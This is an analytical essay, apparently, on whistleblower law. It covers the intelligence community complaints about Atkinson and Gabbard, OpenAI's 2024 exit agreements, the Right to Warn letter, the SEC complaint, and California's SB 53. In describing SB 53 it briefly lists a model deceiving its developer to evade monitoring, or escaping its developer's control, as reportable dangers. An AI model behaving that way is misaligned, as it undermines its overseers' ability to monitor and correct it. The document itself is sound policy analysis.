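Fox doubted the first allegation because the complainant "could not have reasonably known" why someone had limited the report's distribution, and because there are many proper reasons to restrict sensitive intelligence. The second reason is sound, but the first would defeat most complaints about political motives, because evidence of a leader's motive is usually in conversations that junior staff do not attend.

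Fox seems to apply this standard more widely. In the six months to March 2026, the Intelligence Community Inspector General rejected another urgent concern partly because the complainant lacked first-hand knowledge of officials' intent. An inspector general has to reject pure speculation, but he can ask officials for their reasons and check those reasons against the records, which a complainant cannot do.

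The same disagreement about evidence underlies ODNI's attack on Atkinson. In April 2026 Gabbard released documents from the 2019 case and accused him of helping to manufacture a conspiracy against Trump. According to ODNI's *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump* (2026), Atkinson interviewed only four people: the complainant, a friend of the complainant and two character witnesses. ODNI says that none of them had heard the call and that Atkinson never asked for the transcript. It also says that he ignored the Justice Department's advice and asked other inspectors general whether they could continue if someone stopped him.

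Some of this criticism is fair. Atkinson knew that a transcript existed, and he would have lost little by asking for it, even if the White House had refused. When investigators asked the complainant who else knew about the disclosure, the complainant did not mention having already contacted Democratic staff on the House committee. The complainant admitted this only in October 2019, after the press had reported it. An inspector general would want to know about that contact when judging the complainant's motives, although it does not make the allegation false.

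The charge that Atkinson did not conduct a full investigation is weaker. He had 14 days to decide whether the complaint appeared credible, and he testified that he had not established whether the alleged acts took place. The definition of an urgent concern did not require first-hand knowledge. The White House's own record later confirmed a central part of the complaint, that Trump had asked Zelensky to look into his rival Joe Biden, though people still disagree about whether that request was improper.

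ODNI also says at one point that Atkinson transmitted the complaint to Congress against the Justice Department's advice, but according to its own chronology, he told the House committee only that the complaint existed. Gabbard released this criticism while the complaint about her was still unresolved, so she had an interest in arguing that the channel was open to political abuse. The documents still deserve attention, separately from her description of them.

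### Dismissing inspectors general

The sole-authority amendment is useful only if an inspector general can use it without losing his job. After Atkinson's removal, Congress required presidents to give detailed, case-specific reasons before removing an inspector general. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, citing changing priorities, without the required 30 days' notice. One was Robert Storch of the Defense Department, whose office handles urgent concerns from the NSA and the other defence intelligence agencies. The ICIG's post was already vacant, and Johnson was filling it in an acting capacity.

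Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had broken the law but refused to reinstate them, because he could give proper notice and remove them again 30 days later. On that reasoning, the notice rule can delay a dismissal and force a president to explain it, but cannot prevent it. An inspector general who receives an urgent complaint about the President would have to assume that forwarding it could lead to dismissal.

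The government can also pressure complainants' lawyers. Bakaj represented both the 2019 and the 2025 complainants (Klepper, *Attorney says Gabbard is holding up a complaint about her actions*, 2026). So did Mark Zaid, whose security clearance the Trump administration revoked. In December 2025 Judge Amir Ali called the revocation "retribution" and ordered the government to restore the clearance (Bloomberg Government, *Judge Reinstates Whistleblower Lawyer Zaid's Clearance*, 2025). The order is preliminary, and the case has gone to a federal appeals court. The Knight Institute, a free-speech group, argues in its *Amicus Brief* that courts can review clearance decisions that punish lawyers for their choice of clients. A ruling for Zaid would help complainants find lawyers who can read their evidence, but it would not remove the limits Congress placed on employees' own clearance appeals.

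### The accused official still controls delivery

In 2019 the executive branch stopped a complaint by disputing its legal category. The 2022 amendment dealt with that problem, but the 2025 complaint stalled without such a dispute because Gabbard's office still had to provide the guidance. Johnson had decided that the complaint was urgent if true, and Fox kept her decision, although he wrote that he would probably have decided otherwise.

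The amendment can also work against complainants. If Fox had been in office in June 2025 and had found the complaint not urgent, the procedure would have ended before the complainant could ask for guidance. Giving one official sole authority protects a complaint from interference by others, but it makes the outcome depend heavily on who that official is.

Congress left the DNI a role in delivering every complaint that goes through the ICIG, credible or not. The conflict-of-interest rule in Title 5 does not help when the DNI is accused, because it sends the complaint to the DNI. A company would create the same problem if it let its chief executive's lawyers decide how an employee could report the chief executive to a regulator.

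A narrower rule could protect secrets without giving the accused official this control. Congress could set a deadline for security guidance, such as seven days, and let the ICIG issue the guidance if the DNI does not reply in time or is the subject of the complaint. The committees already have cleared staff and secure rooms. The President might still claim privilege, but he would have to do so openly instead of relying on an unanswered request.

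Congress appears not to have passed any law in response to the Gabbard complaint by late October 2026. The ICIG's office made several requests to Congress in its report for the six months ending in March, but did not ask for a deadline for security guidance.

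## What did AI employees ask for, and how have the companies answered?

Employees of AI companies who wanted to report a danger in 2024 had no statute like the one in the Gabbard case, which named the people entitled to hear the complaint. Many who left OpenAI had also signed a promise never to criticise the company, and the public campaign to protect AI whistleblowers grew largely out of anger at those contracts.

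### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team on the long-term risks of AI, resigned within days of a product launch. Other former employees said almost nothing in public about what was going on. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, reported that one reason was OpenAI's exit agreement, which barred people from ever criticising the company or even admitting that the agreement existed.

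A person who refused to sign, or who signed and then spoke out, could lose all of her vested equity, the stake in the company she had already earned by working there. Technology workers usually think of this equity as pay they have received. At OpenAI it was often worth more than the salary and could reach millions of dollars.

Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign. He had quit because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AI that is generally smarter than people), and he wanted to stay free to say so. He estimated that the equity he expected to lose made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. He was still bound by the duty of confidentiality he had accepted when he joined, so he could give his opinion of OpenAI and discuss public facts, but he could not reveal what he had learned inside.

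Most people in his position signed. Documents that Vox published five days after the first report help explain why. OpenAI's separation letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign if they wanted to keep their equity, and in two cases the papers expired after seven days. When one employee asked for two more weeks to review them, a company representative replied that not signing could affect the employee's equity and that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called the threat to vested equity "egregious and unusual".

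One former employee hired a lawyer and held out. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his equity and instead told him that he could not take part in future tender offers, the occasional sales at which holders of shares in a private company can turn them into cash. Someone excluded from every sale may never be able to cash in shares that are valuable on paper.

### How OpenAI backed down

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised the day after the first report. He said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

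Altman's account is harder to accept because in April 2023 he signed the papers that set up the company holding OpenAI's equity. They let the company cancel a departing employee's stake if she did not sign a release within 60 days. They also let it reduce a dismissed employee's stake to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion", and choose who could sell. His signature doesn't prove that he had read those clauses, since chief executives sign long documents that lawyers have prepared, but he was responsible for them either way.

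His statement that OpenAI had never taken back equity may well be true, but it is a weak defence, because most people gave in to the threat and the company did not need to carry it out.

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed. If it kept that promise, Kokotajlo did not lose his equity after all. According to CNBC, the company also said it would not enforce the ban on criticism and would remove it from its standard exit papers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described the release as covering a majority of past employees.

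The exception was for mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. Usually only senior people can negotiate such a promise, so the exception probably left some of the best-informed former employees barred from criticising the company. The release also did not lift anyone's duty of confidentiality.

OpenAI was vaguer about tender offers. It told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work" and that it did not expect this to change. But the worry was about people who had refused to sign or had criticised the company, wherever they worked next.

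OpenAI made substantial concessions within a week, under pressure from the press and its own staff. But a company can reverse a policy change it made voluntarily, and as Bullock and Arnold point out, the law still allowed any other AI company to propose the same terms.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven worked or had worked at OpenAI, and two had links to Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo signed it, and the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it.

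All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only person to sign by name while employed at one of the companies. Thirteen signatories are too few to show what the rest of the industry thought, but it is significant that some of the people asking for the right to speak openly did not feel able to use their own names.

The signatories asked the companies to commit to four things:

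1. A company would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and would not punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay.
2. It would set up a "verifiably anonymous" way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It would support open criticism, including in public, as long as employees protected trade secrets.
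4. It would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

OpenAI's concessions in May had mostly met the first commitment. The other three commitments went further because they covered information that was not already public.

William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who signed the letter, explains the difference between trade secrets and confidential information in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. He defines a trade secret as information about how a system works that would help a competitor copy it. Confidential information is much broader and can include anything the company has not published. If managers say in a meeting that they do not care whether their system treats people fairly, that remark is confidential, but it would not help a competitor copy the system. Under the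 third commitment, an employee could repeat the remark in public but could not publish the system's design.

The fourth commitment has no such exclusion, and Saunders applies it to all confidential information related to a concern, which can include trade secrets. This commitment is the most controversial of the four and the furthest from the intelligence model, in which an employee whose complaint stalls has no lawful way to take secret information to the press.

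### Who decides that a channel has failed?

Companies have good reasons to be wary of the fourth commitment. An employee may be wrong about the danger or angry about something else, and once she has published a trade secret, the company can't make it secret again. Publishing the details of a danger can also be dangerous. And if any colleague might decide that the official process has failed and go public, managers may discuss risks less frankly or stop writing them down, which would make the company less safe and leave investigators with less evidence.

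The letter's signatories anticipated part of this, accepting that people should not release confidential information unnecessarily. They also offered the companies a bargain. Employees would use an adequate anonymous process before going public, but they should remain free to warn the public until their company had one. A company could therefore make public disclosure much less likely by building a good channel.

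Saunders suggests a partial solution for concerns whose details would be dangerous to publish. An independent organisation could receive the evidence in confidence and then say publicly that several employees had raised serious concerns about a subject, without describing those concerns. This would work only if the public trusted the organisation, and an accused company would find it hard to rebut an unspecified charge.

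Saunders takes the opposite view from the companies on internal trust. He thinks small problems do less harm if staff can discuss them openly than if the company hides them and the cover-up later makes news. Both effects seem plausible, and which is larger probably depends on whether employees use the freedom mainly for the concerns it was meant for. Saunders says it should not protect someone who uses it to complain about her manager, or who posts about a concern without trying the official process.

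The letter does not say who decides whether a process was adequate or has failed. Saunders gives an example in which company policy allows 30 days for a reply. The employee waits, hears nothing, and then talks to a reporter while revealing as little as she can. This is a better rule than the open-ended wait for security guidance that intelligence employees face. But failure is harder to establish if the company replies on day 29 that it looked into the matter and found no problem. The employee and the company may disagree about whether that reply is adequate, and because both have an interest in the outcome, someone outside the company would have to judge.

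Two years later, even some of the strongest advocates for AI whistleblowers were not asking Congress or the states to protect public disclosure. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, note that international best practice protects it when the danger is urgent or grave, or when wrongdoing persists and nobody deals with it. They still advise against including this protection in American AI laws because it would be "unprecedented in the US". That claim is too sweeping, since the 1989 Act already protects some public disclosures by federal employees, but it may be right as a judgement about what legislators would accept for private companies.

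### The complaint to the SEC

The next challenge to OpenAI's contracts relied on existing law. On 1 July 2024, a lawyer for "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers wrote to the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices dealings with investors, about a complaint they had filed there. Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reported that whistleblowers had given a copy to Senator Chuck Grassley's office.

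The whistleblowers' law firm summarised the allegations in Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024). According to the firm, OpenAI's agreements:

- banned criticism without an exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC;
- required the company's consent before an employee gave confidential information to federal authorities;
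- required employees to keep the agreements themselves confidential, even though the terms were unlawful;
- made employees give up the payments that Congress offers to whistleblowers.

The second allegation is the most serious. Even the DNI has no formal veto over a complaint, but a company whose consent is required could refuse, and would learn who wanted to report it. The fourth matters because the SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in a successful case, which may be their only compensation for a lost career.

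These are one side's claims, and OpenAI had already promised in May to drop the ban on criticism. The firm asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a non-disclosure agreement, fine OpenAI for each improper one, and make it tell all past and current employees of their right to report violations.

Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August asking whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms. He also asked how many employees had requested permission to give information to federal authorities since 2023, and whether OpenAI had granted it. The answers would show whether the company had used the consent rule, but a low number of requests would be ambiguous, because employees who want to report their employer are unlikely to ask it for permission first.

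The complaint relied on the SEC's Rule 21F-17. As FindLaw reproduces it, the rule bars "any action to impede" a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement for that purpose. There is an exception for some information about legal representation. Because the rule covers any action, a company can break it just by requiring people to sign an agreement that impedes such reports, even if it never sues anyone.

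The SEC first applied the rule to a contract in a case against KBR, an engineering company. KBR had made some witnesses in internal investigations sign statements warning that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter without its legal team's approval. The National Whistleblower Center reports that KBR paid a $130,000 penalty and stopped the practice.

The rule leaves a large gap for AI employees because it protects only communication with one agency about one kind of wrongdoing. An OpenAI employee could use it if they believed the company had lied to investors about its safety tests, but probably not if they believed the tests were honest and the model was still too dangerous to release.

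The penalties are also small for companies of this size. GAO's *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026) counts 32 SEC enforcement actions over attempts to impede reports between 2011 and November 2024, including 11 in fiscal year 2024, the most in any year. The largest penalty was $18 million, which is about 0.02 percent of what OpenAI was worth in May 2024 (about $80 billion). The notice to employees may be the more useful remedy, because they learn from it that the threat in their contract can't be enforced.

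### Why unenforceable contracts still work

People often obey contracts that no court would enforce. The specialists GAO interviewed said that courts would probably not enforce very broad non-disclosure agreements against someone reporting wrongdoing, but that employees may not know this. Even those who suspect it may need to pay a lawyer to be sure, and pay again if the company sues. Several specialists also mentioned the fear of a long legal fight, and one said that people can fear being shut out of a whole field more than losing a job.

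This evidence comes from interviews with six organisations that advise employees or employers. It shows that experienced people believe such agreements prevent reports, but not how many. Officials at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, gave GAO more concrete evidence. They said that some people had declined to talk to them, or had told them less, because of such agreements. Some contracts also required people to tell the company when an investigator contacted them, which gave the company time to prepare its answers.

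OpenAI's agreements had the same effect with much more money at stake. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic, another leading AI company, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. An employee may be unable to sell that equity, worth roughly $245,000 to $317,000 a year, without the company's cooperation. Equity gives an AI company some of the power that a security clearance gives an intelligence agency, and also gives it power over people who have already left.

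Employees whose right to live in the United States depends on their job have a further reason to stay quiet, because if they are fired they could have to leave the country before a court hears their case. Ganz and Koch want the law to let them stay temporarily when there is reasonable cause to believe their allegation.

Existing protections against contracts that silence employees mostly cover disclosures of unlawful conduct. California's Silenced No More Act, in force since 2022, bars employers from using exit agreements to stop people from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace.

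### What would a trustworthy company channel look like?

California's SB 53 now requires the largest developers to have an internal reporting process, so the details of company channels matter more than they did in 2024. A company can call almost anything a whistleblower channel. Saunders gives the example of a phone line to a single board member, who can identify the caller and keep an embarrassing complaint quiet. He prefers a channel that sends an anonymous report simultaneously to every board member, any relevant regulator, and a technical expert in a government body without regulatory power, so that no single recipient can suppress it.

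Ganz and Koch reach similar conclusions from general whistleblower law. Koch runs the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports AI company insiders and campaigns for companies to publish their reporting policies. The table lists what the letter's signatories and these later proposals would require, and readers could use it to assess any company's published policy.

| Question | The 2024 letter and Saunders | Ganz and Koch |
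|---|---|---|
| Who may report? | Current and former employees | Also contractors, job applicants, board members and outside safety testers |
| Who receives an internal report? | The whole board | A channel independent of executives and company lawyers, ideally run by the board |
| Who outside may receive one? | Regulators and an independent expert organisation | State attorneys general, agencies, law enforcement and members of Congress |
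| When does the reporter hear back? | Within 30 days, in Saunders's example | Monthly updates |
| May she go public? | Yes, if other routes fail | Not recommended for US law |
| Who learns the results? | The independent body may issue a general warning | Directors every quarter; the public through anonymised figures from the authorities |

Keeping executives and company lawyers out of the channel looks like the most important of these requirements. Without it, a complaint about the chief executive could end up with lawyers who take instructions from him, much as the complaint about Gabbard depended on her own office's lawyers.

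Anonymity is hard to guarantee. Specialists from two of the organisations GAO consulted wanted channels that managers cannot trace, because many employers can monitor what staff send on company systems. This is presumably why the signatories asked for anonymity that employees could verify. But no software can hide the identity of someone who reports a test result that only four people have seen. That person would still need protection from retaliation, which some recipients of reports cannot offer. Saunders suggests the FTC as one possible regulator to receive reports. GAO found that the FTC has no power to protect people who report to it. It also found that the Labor Department office that investigates retaliation under more than 20 other laws cannot act on complaints of retaliation for reporting to the FTC.

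### A memo to OpenAI's board

Leopold Aschenbrenner's case shows why a company that provides a reporting channel also needs to protect the people who use it. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024. According to the account Zvi summarises in *OpenAI #8*, he had written a memo about protecting OpenAI's model weights and technical secrets from espionage, particularly by the Chinese Communist Party, and shared it with the board after a major security incident. He says HR gave him a formal warning for sharing it and called his concern about Chinese spying racist and unconstructive. Before he was fired, he says, interviewers questioned him about his views on safety and his team's loyalty to the company.

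OpenAI has denied that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised led to his dismissal. Most of the detail comes from him, and he has an obvious interest in the dispute, while a company may have reasons for a dismissal that it does not want to publish. The claim about the written warning is narrower and should be easier to check, because a personnel department would normally keep a copy.

If that claim is right, it is troubling whatever the reason for the dismissal. Aschenbrenner took a security problem to the people who supervise the company's executives, whereas publishing it could have helped the spies he was worried about. Even a cautious company should want its employees to report a weakness this way, and a formal warning would discourage his colleagues from reporting the next one.

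## What does California's SB 53 protect?

When OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in 2024, no statute had been written specifically for AI employees. One might now protect someone who sent a similar memo. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, mainly requires AI developers to publish safety information. It also added sections 1107 to 1107.2 to the state's Labor Code. These sections, in force since January 2026, protect some employees who report a danger even if their company has broken no law.

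SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

### Which dangers can an employee report?

SB 53 prohibits a frontier developer from retaliating against a covered employee for making a protected disclosure, or using a policy or contract to prevent one. Section 1107, as FindLaw reproduces it, defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include thefts of model weights that lead to injury or loss of property, losses of control that injure someone, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring also counts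 if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

A covered employee may report a violation of SB 53's safety and transparency rules. She may also report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that the company's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of these things:

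- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful federal government activity, harm that the model did not materially contribute to, and information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form. Under section 1107.2, a fall in equity value does not count towards the $1 billion.

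These limits exclude some serious dangers. In the example from Bullock and Arnold, a company releases a model that will plan crippling cyberattacks for anyone who manipulates it a little. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, concludes in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* that the definition does not cover a cyberattack that a person directs, however large. On that reading, an employee could not rely on the new danger provision in the case its supporters had used to show why AI employees need one. The Institute also points out that a model could contribute to hundreds of deaths at different times and places without any single incident reaching the threshold.

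### How sure does she have to be?

The employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that her information shows a danger of this kind or a violation, but she can be wrong and still be protected. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) argues that the law departs from standard whistleblower law by requiring whistleblowers to show more than a good-faith belief. But California's general whistleblower statute also requires reasonable cause, and the 1989 federal Act requires a reasonable belief.

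The harder problem is that an employee must reasonably believe the danger is large enough for the law to cover. A reasonable estimate should be enough, so Tracy Rosenberg of the privacy group Oakland Privacy overstated the burden when she told the San Francisco Public Press that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to predict the amount of damage. But few engineers can estimate casualties with much confidence, and someone who is unsure whether a danger threatens 30 people or 300 may decide to say nothing.

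A covered employee, such as one responsible for preventing critical safety incidents, may report a danger before anything has happened. The San Francisco Public Press reported that the law mostly protects employees only after someone has been hurt, but this seems to be a misreading. Most critical safety incidents do require actual harm, but the definition of an incident determines which employees are protected, not what they may report.

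### Where can the report go?

A covered employee has protection if she reports to:

- the Attorney General;
- a federal authority;
- a person with authority over her;
- another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem.

She can report to any of them first. Nobody at the company has to approve or forward her report, so it could not be delayed the way the complaint about Gabbard was. The section does not protect disclosures to the press or the public, even in an emergency.

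SB 53 does not define "federal authority," and both Luskin and the Institute for Law & AI doubt whether the term includes members of Congress. Until a court decides, an employee would be safer reporting to a federal agency. Luskin also finds it unclear whether "the Attorney General" means California's or the federal one, but this probably makes no difference, because the federal Attorney General is a federal authority.

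Employees can use a telephone hotline that the state Attorney General already ran. According to *SB 53*, an April 2025 analysis by the Senate Judiciary Committee, the office must keep the caller's identity confidential during its initial review and refer calls to the appropriate authority for "review and possible investigation". The Institute for Law & AI is therefore mistaken to write that the external channels have no confidentiality requirements, although the duty the committee describes covers only the initial review. Employees' reports are also exempt from the state's public records law.

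SB 53 gives employees a way to report dangers and some protection, but it places only a weak duty on the state to act. The Attorney General may pass a report to the Legislature, the Governor, state agencies or the federal government, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The law does not require the office to investigate the danger or respond to the employee. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the Attorney General also has no clear mandate to intervene if the company has broken no law.

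### Reporting a broken law

Section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower statute, protects employees in every industry, whatever their job. An employee needs reasonable cause to believe her information reveals a violation of law. She may take it to a government or law enforcement agency, to a person with authority over her, or to a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. Section 1107.1 expressly preserves this right for AI employees who are not covered employees.

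SB 53 made the older statute more useful by creating new legal duties for AI companies, because an employee can now report a breach of any of them. For example, large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though a statement made reasonably and in good faith is not a violation.

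This may matter more than the new protection for reporting dangers, because a product manager can notice that her company skipped an outside review it had promised before release without having to estimate casualties.

### Three people with the same test report

Suppose a large developer in San Francisco is about to release a model. An internal test shows that the model gives expert-level help with making a chemical weapon, and the report estimates one attack could kill 60 people. Three people read the report and each tells the Attorney General about the danger: a safety researcher who designed the test, a product engineer who works on the payment page, and a tester employed by an outside firm.

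The safety researcher is clearly a covered employee, and the danger she reported is a kind that SB 53 lists and is serious enough to meet the law's threshold. The company therefore may not punish her for reporting it.

The product engineer has the same information, but assessing it is not part of her job. Unless a court reads "covered employee" very broadly, section 1107.1 does not protect her report of the danger. Section 1102.5 would help only if she had reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking a law, and SB 53 does not prohibit a company from releasing a dangerous model. Before she calls the hotline, she should check whether the company promised in its published framework not to release a model with this capability. If it did, she can report a violation instead.

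The contracted tester may know more about the danger than the engineer does, but she probably isn't protected if the developer retaliates against her. She could argue that she is legally the developer's employee. The Institute for Law & AI thinks this might work for someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, warns employers about the state's broad definition of an employee and about joint-employer liability, under which two companies can be responsible for the same worker. If she won that argument, she would be a covered employee because testing for dangers is her whole job, but she would have to risk her contract to find out whether she was protected.

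If the attack would harm only 40 people, the researcher's report of the danger loses its protection too, and she is left with section 1102.5. The threshold counts deaths and serious injuries together, so an attack that killed 40 people and seriously injured 15 would still qualify. It applies to the possible toll of a single incident, not the expected toll. She could reasonably call a one-in-ten chance of an attack that kills 400 people a material risk of more than 50 deaths, but a near-certain attack that would harm exactly 40 would not qualify, even though the expected toll is about 40 in both cases. It is hard to see why the law should protect a report of the first danger and not the second.

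Finally, suppose the danger is again to 60 people, but the company falsely announces that its tests found its model gives no meaningful help with chemical weapons, and all three want to report the false statement. The researcher can rely on both sections and the engineer on section 1102.5, so their job titles no longer matter much. The tester still has to prove that she is an employee.

| Reporter | Danger to 60 people | Danger to 40 people | False statement about the danger to 60 |
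|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | Protected | Only if she can point to a violation of law | Protected |
| Product engineer | Only if a court treats her as covered, or she can point to a violation | Only if she can point to a violation of law | Protected |
| Contracted tester | Only if a court treats her as an employee | Only if she is an employee and can point to a violation | Only if a court treats her as an employee |

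If the false statement concerned the danger to 40 people, even the researcher and the engineer might have difficulty claiming protection. SB 53 forbids false statements about catastrophic risk, and a danger below the threshold does not count as catastrophic. They would need to report some other violation, such as a false claim that the company had followed its framework.

### The anonymous process inside the company

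A large frontier developer must give covered employees a "reasonable internal process" for reporting these dangers and violations anonymously. Each month, it must tell the reporter how its investigation is going and what it has done in response. The developer therefore needs a way to reply to someone it cannot identify, such as a numbered mailbox that the reporter can check. The section does not set a deadline for finishing the investigation or require the developer to fix what it finds.

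At least once a quarter, the company must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors. If an employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share that disclosure with the accused person, but the text in FindLaw does not expressly forbid it to do so. The exclusion also does not stop the company from putting the process under lawyers who report to the accused executive.

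The Institute for Law & AI notes that companies may also try to work out who made an anonymous report. This is easier if only covered employees can use the process. An employee who is identified may not be protected, because the two parts of section 1107.1 have different standards. She may use the internal process if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause. An honest employee with a badly mistaken theory could therefore follow the official process, be fired for it, and have no claim under this section. The legislature could fix this by protecting anyone who uses the process in good faith.

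### What happens if the company retaliates?

Covered employees can sue over retaliation. Suppose the company fires the safety researcher two weeks after her report and blames missed deadlines. She must first show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the firing, though it doesn't have to be the only or main reason. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

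This difference in the burden of proof could decide a case. If the judge thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the company would have fired the researcher over the deadlines anyway, she should win, because 60 percent is well short of the clear and convincing standard. An NSA analyst would lose on the same evidence, since her agency only has to show that its explanation is more likely than not. The researcher also takes her case to someone outside the organisation that punished her.

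An employee who sues can ask for an injunction before the trial, for example to keep her job until the case is decided. The court must issue appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company violated SB 53's whistleblower protections. In deciding whether temporary relief is just, it must also consider whether her treatment would frighten other covered employees. The injunction stays in force during an appeal, but it does not stop the company from disciplining her for unrelated conduct. For someone whose work permit or unsold equity depends on her job, an early injunction may be worth more than a payment several years later.

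If the employee wins, the court may order the company to pay her lawyer's fees. Luskin criticises the section because it does not mention back pay, compensatory damages or punitive damages, and expects the omission to cause more litigation. Greenberg Traurig and the Institute for Law & AI both think employees can recover damages. They are probably right, because the section adds to the remedies in other state laws rather than replacing them. Luskin also points out that SB 53 permits arbitration agreements, so a company may be able to move the dispute from a public court to a private arbitrator.

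The fine for violating SB 53's whistleblower protections is too small to deter a large company. California's Labor Commissioner can impose up to $10,000 per violation, which is at most 0.002 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. A separate penalty of up to $1 million applies to large developers that break the law's publication and reporting rules, make false statements or fail to follow their own frameworks. The maximum penalty for lying about a danger is therefore a hundred times the maximum fine for firing the employee who reported the lie. The threat of a lawsuit with no fixed limit on damages is a better deterrent, but only if the employee is willing to sue.

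### How "employees" became "covered employees"

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 after Newsom vetoed his stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts. Their June 2025 report recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

Wiener's March 2025 draft of SB 53 protected any of a developer's employees who reported a risk that could harm more than 100 people. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), dated 16 July, describes a version that also barred developers from using contracts to silence outside firms that assess catastrophic risk, or those firms' staff. That version did not forbid a developer to retaliate against such a firm, so the developer could still have stopped hiring it.

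Most of the narrowing came in amendments between 2 and 5 September. They changed "employee" to "covered employee" and removed the provision for outside firms. The cyberattack provision had included models that "assist" an attack, but the amended version covered only models that acted without meaningful human oversight. The amendments also limited dangers to those arising from a single incident, while the July version had also included those arising from a "scheme, or course of conduct".

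At least one amendment went against the companies, lowering the threshold from 100 people to 50. But the change to "covered employee" was easy to miss. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second *SB 53* (2025), dated 11 September, opens with a list of the significant ways the bill had narrowed. The list includes the removal of contractors but omits the new limit on employees, which appears only in the detailed description several pages later.

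It is not publicly known who asked for that limit. When the San Francisco Public Press asked Wiener about the late amendments, he could not recall the details, and his spokesperson would not name the people involved. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, said AI companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider the harm insiders might do by revealing proprietary information.

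### Is a narrower class better?

Gandhi defends the compromise, arguing that if too many people have whistleblower protection, many more might use it unfairly against the companies, and that the companies' concern for their trade secrets is legitimate. The Institute for Law & AI argues that the people responsible for preventing incidents are also likely to make better-informed reports. An Attorney General's office with little AI expertise could waste a lot of time on mistaken complaints from people who had seen only part of the evidence.

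SB 53 does not protect a disgruntled engineer who gives secrets to a reporter or a competitor, which weakens the trade secrets argument. The argument that people who report dangers should be well informed is better, but the definition of a covered employee depends on responsibilities rather than knowledge. An engineer who is not covered but has read the whole test report may be better informed than a covered employee on another team. The reasonable-cause standard already denies protection to people who are only guessing.

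Critics also say the narrow class leaves out people who are well placed to see a danger. As Ganz and Koch point out in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, outside testers do not have the same incentive as insiders to approve a release, yet a developer can use a non-disclosure agreement to stop them from warning a regulator. Ganz and Koch also object that SB 53 leaves it to employees to report specific dangers from released models. A company must publish a summary of its risk assessment before a release, but if it discovers a new danger afterwards, it generally has no duty to report that danger until harm occurs.

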